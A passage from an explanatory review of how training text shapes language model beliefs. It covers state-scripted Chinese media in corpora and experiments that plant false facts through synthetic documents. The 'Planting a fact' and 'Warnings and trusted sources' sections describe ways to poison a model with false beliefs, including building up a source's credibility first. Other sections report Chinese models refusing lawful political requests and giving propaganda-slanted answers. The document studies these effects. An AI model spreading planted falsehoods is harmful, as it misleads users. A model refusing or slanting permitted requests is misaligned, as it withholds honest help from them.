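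After just 6,400 scripted articles, the copy trained on them gave the more favorable answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons, when about half would be expected if the extra text had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also moved the model in the government's favor, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy, a view that also became more common among students after China's textbook reform.

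This is good evidence that scripted text can shift a model's political answers, and that the effect isn't simply due to training on Chinese. But it probably overstates the effect on a commercial model. Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to offset the articles, and they came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence. The 80 percent figure also counts only which answer was more favorable, so a slight difference in tone counts as much as a reversal.

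The evidence on commercial models is correlational. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China 75 percent of the time. On other questions, they chose each answer about half the time. Using a model as the judge, Waight and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-4o and two Claude models, and for questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

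State text would explain this, but so would ordinary Chinese writers who think better of their country than people writing in English do. To test whether media control matters more generally, the researchers studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorable answers about it tended to be in its own language compared with English. The pattern didn't appear when they asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't just that some languages produce more favorable answers about everything.

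Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, though, and people there may write cautiously about their rulers even without a script from the state. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six results has other possible explanations, but argue that state control best fits all six. That seems reasonable for China, where they could trace the wording from script to corpus to model. For the other 37 countries, they have evidence only from the models. The main tests used models from 2024 or earlier, but they also replicated three of the studies, including this cross-country one, on the newest models available at publication.

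### What Chinese models refuse

Chinese developers work with the same kind of web text and must by law control what their models produce. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, up to 100 times each. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. The table gives the refusal rates for questions in Chinese.

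| Model | Year tested | Origin | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | China | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | China | 36 |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | China | 32 |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | China | 10 |
| Five Llama and GPT models | 2023 and 2025 | United States | 0 to 3 |

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. It is hard to tell from an inaccurate answer alone whether it results from censorship or ignorance.

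Pan and Xu compared answers in Chinese and English to test whether training text explained the refusals. Decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese web but not from the English one. If those gaps caused the refusals, switching to English should have prevented most of them. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, such as information about top leaders, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain the refusals.

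So training text alone doesn't seem to explain the censorship. But this argument has a gap, because Chinese developers can also filter English text, and the rules require them to filter all training text. The study also can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, but it also came from an academic group, which might have been less cautious anyway.

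### Newer models

Most of the models Pan and Xu tested are three years old, and even the DeepSeek model dates from early 2025. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organizing a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government between versions. The table gives the percentage of English requests the models refused.

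| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86 | 24 | 29 |
| Four American models | 23 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. Ignorance can't explain the difference, since a model that knows how to organize a petition in one country knows how to do it in another. The American models also refused more often when the request was about China, perhaps because petitioning is riskier there, so censorship may not explain all of the gap in the Chinese models' refusals. But that gap was nearly three times as large as the American models' gap.

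The Chinese models refused requests to mobilize people in support of the government more often (54 percent) than requests that criticized it without organizing anyone (42 percent). This resembles what researchers have found in China's censorship of social media, which tolerates much criticism but suppresses collective action. The models are less selective than the human system, since they also refused many requests for ordinary criticism.

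Liu and colleagues then gave the Chinese models the same requests and asked them only to classify how much each would help people organize. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly labeled political criticism as involving no organizing 95 percent of the time. These models could therefore distinguish criticism from organizing, even though their refusals often didn't follow that distinction. The study doesn't identify the stage of training that produced the refusals, and some may have come from a separate filter that blocks a request before the model answers.

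### From refusing to reframing

Most tests of chatbot censorship count refusals, perhaps because they are easy to count. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that censorship can continue after refusals disappear. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused to answer a quarter of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. The two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but a judge model gave their answers the maximum score of 5 for following the official account. The test was small, and the study's judge models flagged political evasion two to three times as often as people did. But human reviewers also rated 94 percent of an older Qwen model's Chinese answers as propaganda.

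A larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found the same trend in models that accept images. It covered 21,708 answers from nine models. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell while answers promoting the official account became more common. Such an answer might describe the detention camps in Xinjiang as vocational training centers. It gives the user no sign that anything is missing, whereas a user who is refused can at least tell that the subject is sensitive.

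Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, which would raise a rate of 10 percent to 25 percent. The increase was about the same for Chinese and non-Chinese models, as one would expect if some of the slant comes from Chinese text that all the developers use. The Chinese models also had higher rates overall, so their developers' own choices or data probably add to the slant.

Differences among Chinese models support the same conclusion. Human reviewers rated 88 percent of Chinese answers from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B as accurate and none as propaganda. A related Zhipu model with the same architecture but different post-training scored much closer to the official account. Zhipu can draw on the same Chinese web for both models, so the web's contents can't fully explain the difference. In Frank's wider screen, only four of the 38 models with usable results were much more likely to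 censor questions about China than matching questions about other countries, and one of the four was Amazon's Nova.

### Silence and ignorance

A model that won't discuss an event may never have learned about it, or it may have learned about it and then been trained not to answer. The difference matters for judging how complete the control is. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without hazardous biology text mostly lacked that knowledge. The evidence on Chinese models points more toward training not to answer.

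Frank trained a simple classifier to separate politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones using the models' internal activity on five topics, then tested it on a sixth. At the best point in each of eight models, the classifier was right 94 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models therefore represent political sensitivity as something general, which could let them apply one policy to many subjects.

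However, a model can recognize that a question is sensitive without having learned the answer. Better evidence of knowledge comes from a Zhipu model, GLM-Z1, which answered all 32 of Frank's questions accurately and in detail in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. It refused questions on the same subject in Chinese. Training had clearly not removed its knowledge of the event, at least in English.

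Frank also tried weakening the internal signal for political sensitivity in four models. Three then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers, though nearly half of their answers had already been accurate. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but confused the events with others, such as Pearl Harbor. Its knowledge of the subject seems harder to separate from its tendency to censor it, so a model that refuses to answer may not always have usable knowledge of the subject.

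A censor has practical reasons to make a chatbot refuse questions or give approved answers rather than remove text from its training data. TC260 tells companies to update their list of forbidden keywords at least once a week and their test questions once a month. A company can change a filter or fine-tune a model that often, but it can't repeat pretraining every time a new scandal breaks. Controlling the answers also lets the company keep the large, varied corpus that Cowen thought censorship might ruin.

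Controls added in post-training may be easier to undo than filtering of the training text. In the experiments with hazardous biology, retraining removed safeguards from post-training far more easily than it restored knowledge that a filter had kept out. Anyone can retrain an open-weight Chinese model, so a government that wanted to keep information out of its citizens' models would have to remove the text before pretraining. Nobody outside the companies knows how much text they remove, and a model's answers alone may not reveal it.

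The Chinese government has no authority over OpenAI's or Anthropic's training corpora, but its wording is in them and seems to affect their models' answers. Developers choose what goes into a corpus from the text available to them, much of which is determined by a state when it controls a country's media.

| Measure | State text in foreign models | Chinese developers' own censorship |
|---|---|---|
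| Coverage | 1.64 percent of Chinese documents in an open corpus; up to 24 percent of those naming leaders and institutions | In principle all training text and every answer |
| Leakage | For the developer, the state's text is itself the leak; only 12 percent of it comes from known government or news sites | Sampling rules allow 2 to 4 percent of items to fail; some models answer in English what they refuse in Chinese |
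| Effect | More favorable answers almost 80 percent of the time after 6,400 articles in one model; correlational evidence for commercial models | Refusal of 10 to 60 percent of political questions in older models; more approved answers and fewer refusals in recent Qwen models |
| Durability | Survived post-training in English | Not measured directly; knowledge often remains |
| Resistance | Weaker effect when users ask in English | Knowledge from uncensored text, which some models still use in English |

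## False claims planted in a model's training

A few thousand scripted news articles were enough to shift a model's answers about China. This fits the claim's third premise, that a model has nothing to weigh its training text against. Researchers have tested the premise more directly by training models on statements they know are false. Knowing how people resist false statements helps in judging the results.

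### How people decide whom to believe

People learn most of what they know from others, but they are choosy about whom they learn from. Research on selective social learning has found that people tend to copy those who are competent, those who have prestige (meaning that others already defer to them) and those who agree with the majority. Even small children are selective. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Koenig, Clément and Harris had three- and four-year-olds watch one speaker name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. When the speakers then disagreed about an unfamiliar object, children who had noticed which one was accurate tended to believe that speaker.

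Sperber, Clément and colleagues named the broader ability in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). Speakers often gain by misleading others, so listeners who believed everything would lose out and eventually stop listening. Since people still listen, the argument goes, they must have ways to guard against false information. They judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and they compare the content with what they already believe.

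Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that mass persuasion mostly fails. In his view, propaganda that seems to succeed usually matches what people already thought. Nazi propaganda, for example, worked best where people were already antisemitic. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American general elections, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on people's choice of candidate.

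The main reply is that such studies measure the effect of one more message among many competing ones, so they provide little evidence about the effect of hearing a single message for years. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) also found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* that merely having seen false statements before made people rate them as somewhat truer, even if they knew the right answer. The Chinese textbooks support both sides, since they raised students' trust in officials but didn't change their sense of identity. Vigilance seems to protect people best when they have something to check a claim against.

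### Why training looks indiscriminate

Nothing in pretraining resembles a check on the source. Each time training makes the token that came next more likely, the strength of the push is proportional to

1 − P(token | the tokens before it)

This formula doesn't account for who wrote the text. It also gives implausible content a stronger push, whereas a vigilant reader would discount it. Suppose a document states that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it really weakens with the square. If the model gave "cube" a probability of 0.001, the push is 0.999. If a correct document had said "square" and the model gave that a probability of 0.9, the push would be only 0.1.

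But the formula only requires the model to predict the claim in its context. A model can learn what people write on flat-earth forums without repeating it when a student asks a geography question. Only experiments can establish whether a false claim stays in its context or spreads to the model's other answers.

### Planting a fact and measuring belief

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most of these experiments use. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised many of each. The team fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. They counted a model as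 believing the claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in many contexts, which is the kind of belief that matters to a curator.

The method worked for all but the most implausible claims. After training on documents about a false inverse-cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of the false law and the real inverse-square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one. More capable Claude models were no better at resisting such false claims.

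In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply a language model believed false claims planted in it. They planted 24 claims, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, including the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

- **Generality:** does the model use the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
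- **Robustness:** does it keep to the claim when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns?
- **Internal representation:** does the model's internal activity look the same for the planted claim as for true statements?

For the strictest version of the third test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model. They then trained a simple classifier to separate true from false statements on all subjects but one, and tested it on the remaining subject.

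| Kind of claim | Example | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held up under challenge; the classifier missed all of them |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up under challenge; the classifier missed three of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up, but the classifier could detect them |
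| Contradictions of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often used, but fragile under scrutiny and easy to detect |

A model's prior knowledge therefore works somewhat like the content check in people. Slocum and colleagues predicted fairly well how deeply a claim would take hold from the probability the model assigned to the false answer relative to the true one before training on the claim. This measure explained around 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. Detection by the classifier is weaker evidence of disbelief, because the classifier may have been detecting the style of the synthetic documents.

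Extra reasoning added little resistance to the planted claims. The researchers told a Qwen model to think critically about its planted beliefs for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it rarely rejected them. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still concluded that 450°F was right. It seldom reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning.

A full set of 40,000 planted documents came to about 20 million tokens, or roughly one for every 750,000 tokens in the pretraining of the largest *K2-Horizon* model. Reading the set would take a person about four months full-time, which is far more than a person would normally read on such a subject. The more plausible claims needed only 1 to 5 million tokens. All the planted text came at the end of training, so the same amount scattered through pretraining might have less effect.

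A curator who plants a false claim in a model can also damage its unrelated knowledge by accident. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on one false fact became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on general tests held up. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that unrelated beliefs also changed in a 3-billion-parameter model but were more stable in an 8-billion-parameter one.

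### Warnings and trusted sources

People usually don't believe a story that is labeled as fabricated. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report that language models trained on such stories often do. They wrote documents reporting six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was false. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from 2026, answered as if the claims were true.

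| Treatment | Answers consistent with the claims (%) |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5 |
| Documents with warnings, in the model's input | 15.3 |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6 |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4 |

The model mostly rejected the claims when it had the documents in its input, so it could evidently understand the warnings. But training on the same documents taught it the claims and not the warnings. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Labeling the documents as fiction didn't stop a smaller model from accepting the claims either.

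People can also be influenced by statements marked as false. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave people crime reports with false statements printed in red. Readers who had to do a second task at the same time recommended longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse. Unlike the models, though, these readers were distracted.

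Putting the denial inside the claim did work. When documents stated that Ed Sheeran "did not win" the race, the model learned that he hadn't. Documents that kept the false story but also named the real winner reduced belief to about 40 percent. In an online discussion of the work, one of the researchers recalled an unpublished test that mixed equal amounts of supporting documents and direct denials. Belief in the more far-fetched claims ended up near zero, so a plain contradiction elsewhere in the corpus seems to protect a model much better than a warning label does. This may also explain why models treat Harry Potter as fictional, since many other documents describe him as a character in a book.

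Slocum and colleagues revised their documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and found no difference in how strongly the model believed the claim. Its belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

An earlier experiment, however, showed that a model can learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about those people. Other training examples stated which string stood for which person. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the questions and answers and the other only for statements that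 did not.

The researchers then trained the model on statements about new people, with no questions and answers to check them against. The model made more use of the statements that carried the reliable tag. This resembles what the children did with the two speakers, although nobody had designed the training to produce it. The effect was small but grew with model size. Strangely, on one test the model did better with a new tag than with the reliable one.

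In another version of the experiment, one tag usually marked true statements and the other usually marked false ones, instead of always doing so. The model absorbed false statements from the usually reliable source more than true statements from the usually unreliable one. A curator could exploit this by giving a source a record of accuracy before using it to plant a false claim.

The two findings may be compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were almost perfectly reliable within the training data, while the names that Slocum and colleagues added gave little indication of whether a document would help predict others. A model seems to rely on a source according to how well it agrees with other text, and has no separate way to check whether the source is honest.

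Training can also make a model treat claims in its prompt as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. They then put a new false fact in the prompt and asked simple questions about it. The original model often went along with the fact but nearly always mentioned its source, and it treated the fact as its own knowledge 9 percent of the time. After training on 10,000 facts, the rate was 86 percent. When challenged, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than ones planted by training on the fact itself.

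### False biology that didn't take hold

If false documents can replace what a model knows, they might also keep people from getting dangerous information out of it. Wang and colleagues tried this by teaching a model wrong instructions on four dangerous topics. When they got around its refusals, the model almost always gave the wrong instructions.

O'Brien and colleagues had filtered hazardous biology out of their models' training text, and they hoped that adding false biology would make the models even harder to retrain. They had a Claude model rewrite research papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. They added these documents during midtraining.

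The false documents may have slowed later relearning slightly, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding them worked better than filtering alone. Training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the removed subject, which is odd because false statements shouldn't teach a model the right answers.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents taught the models enough biological terms to exploit clues in the questions. Even a wrong account of an experiment shows which words belong together. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that didn't form a coherent false belief. That fits Slocum and colleagues' finding about consistency, because their documents all described the same imaginary world. No one has tested either explanation directly, but both imply that a censor who spreads assorted falsehoods about a subject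 could leave a model better informed than one who deletes the subject.

### Joining scattered evidence

A corpus can also contain evidence for a fact that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code number. No document named the hidden city, but the models could often say that it was Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it was in. They didn't need the distances in their input or step-by-step reasoning to do this. The ability was unreliable, especially in the smaller model and for more complicated patterns.

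Later work also found mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Imran, Lamb and Atkinson trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on examples of their answers. One chatbot, Pangolin, always replied in German. After seeing some German replies, the model could often name Pangolin as the chatbot that wrote them. It struggled to name the other two, one of which answered yes-or-no questions wrongly while the other used words beginning with vowels, though it was better at describing how they behaved.

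GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the ability may be stronger now. Even the weak form is a problem for a curator who deletes every document that states a fact but keeps documents about its consequences. If a censored event changed travel routes, prices and people's careers, documents about those would still contain traces of it. Such traces could also be evidence against a planted falsehood, though none of these experiments tested whether a model uses them that way.

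### When the false text agrees with itself

In all these cases, a model's resistance to a false claim comes from other training text that contradicts it. The true law of gravity survived because it appears in every physics textbook in the corpus, whereas nothing in the corpus contradicted an invented event dated after the corpus ends. This resistance hinders a curator who changes only a little of the text, but might not hinder one who changes all of it consistently, because no text would be left to contradict the falsehood.

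Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, comes closest to testing this. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others they all followed one false rule for each type of problem. The measure was

share = P(correct answer) / [P(correct answer) + P(all the possible false answers)]

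A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored 55 to 57 percent when the errors were random, slightly favoring the truth, but 49 to 51 percent when the errors followed a consistent false rule. With one false rule of a different kind, the models did favor the truth somewhat.

When the false rule was consistent, small models tended to prefer whichever answer was more frequent in training. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent. Krestnikov concludes that training contains no inherent "truth compass". The models are tiny and arithmetic is an unusually tidy subject, so the exact figures may not carry over to political or historical claims.

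These corpora still contained the true answers. There is no well-known experiment in which someone rewrote a large, varied corpus to be consistent with a falsehood and all its consequences, then trained a model only on that corpus. A model trained only on text from before 1931 is a partial example, because that text contains no correction of an error that everyone made at the time. But nobody planted those errors, and writers of the period disagreed about much else.

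Krestnikov tested Wikipedia text in which half the paragraphs swapped names consistently, for example by turning every "France" into "Japan", and the models showed no preference for the true version. But if every document made that swap, the model would just learn another name for France. Rewriting the training text to support a real falsehood would be very hard, because the falsehood would affect other facts. A curator who wanted a model to believe in inverse-cube gravity would also have to change what the text says about the orbits of the planets, the tides and every satellite launch, and keep all of it consistent. It would be easier with a claim that affects little else, such as who gave an order at a secret meeting.

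| Measure | Planted claims |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Small: about 20 million tokens of planted text, added to models pretrained on far more |
| Leakage | The true version, which the model had usually learned already |
| Effect | Strong for plausible claims; partial for those that contradict basic knowledge; none clearly useful for false biology |
| Durability | Most claims survived debate and longer reasoning; direct denials in the same training text seem to prevent belief |
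| Resistance | Contradictions elsewhere in the corpus, and a weak learned preference for reliable sources; little from warning labels, and almost none against a consistent false rule |
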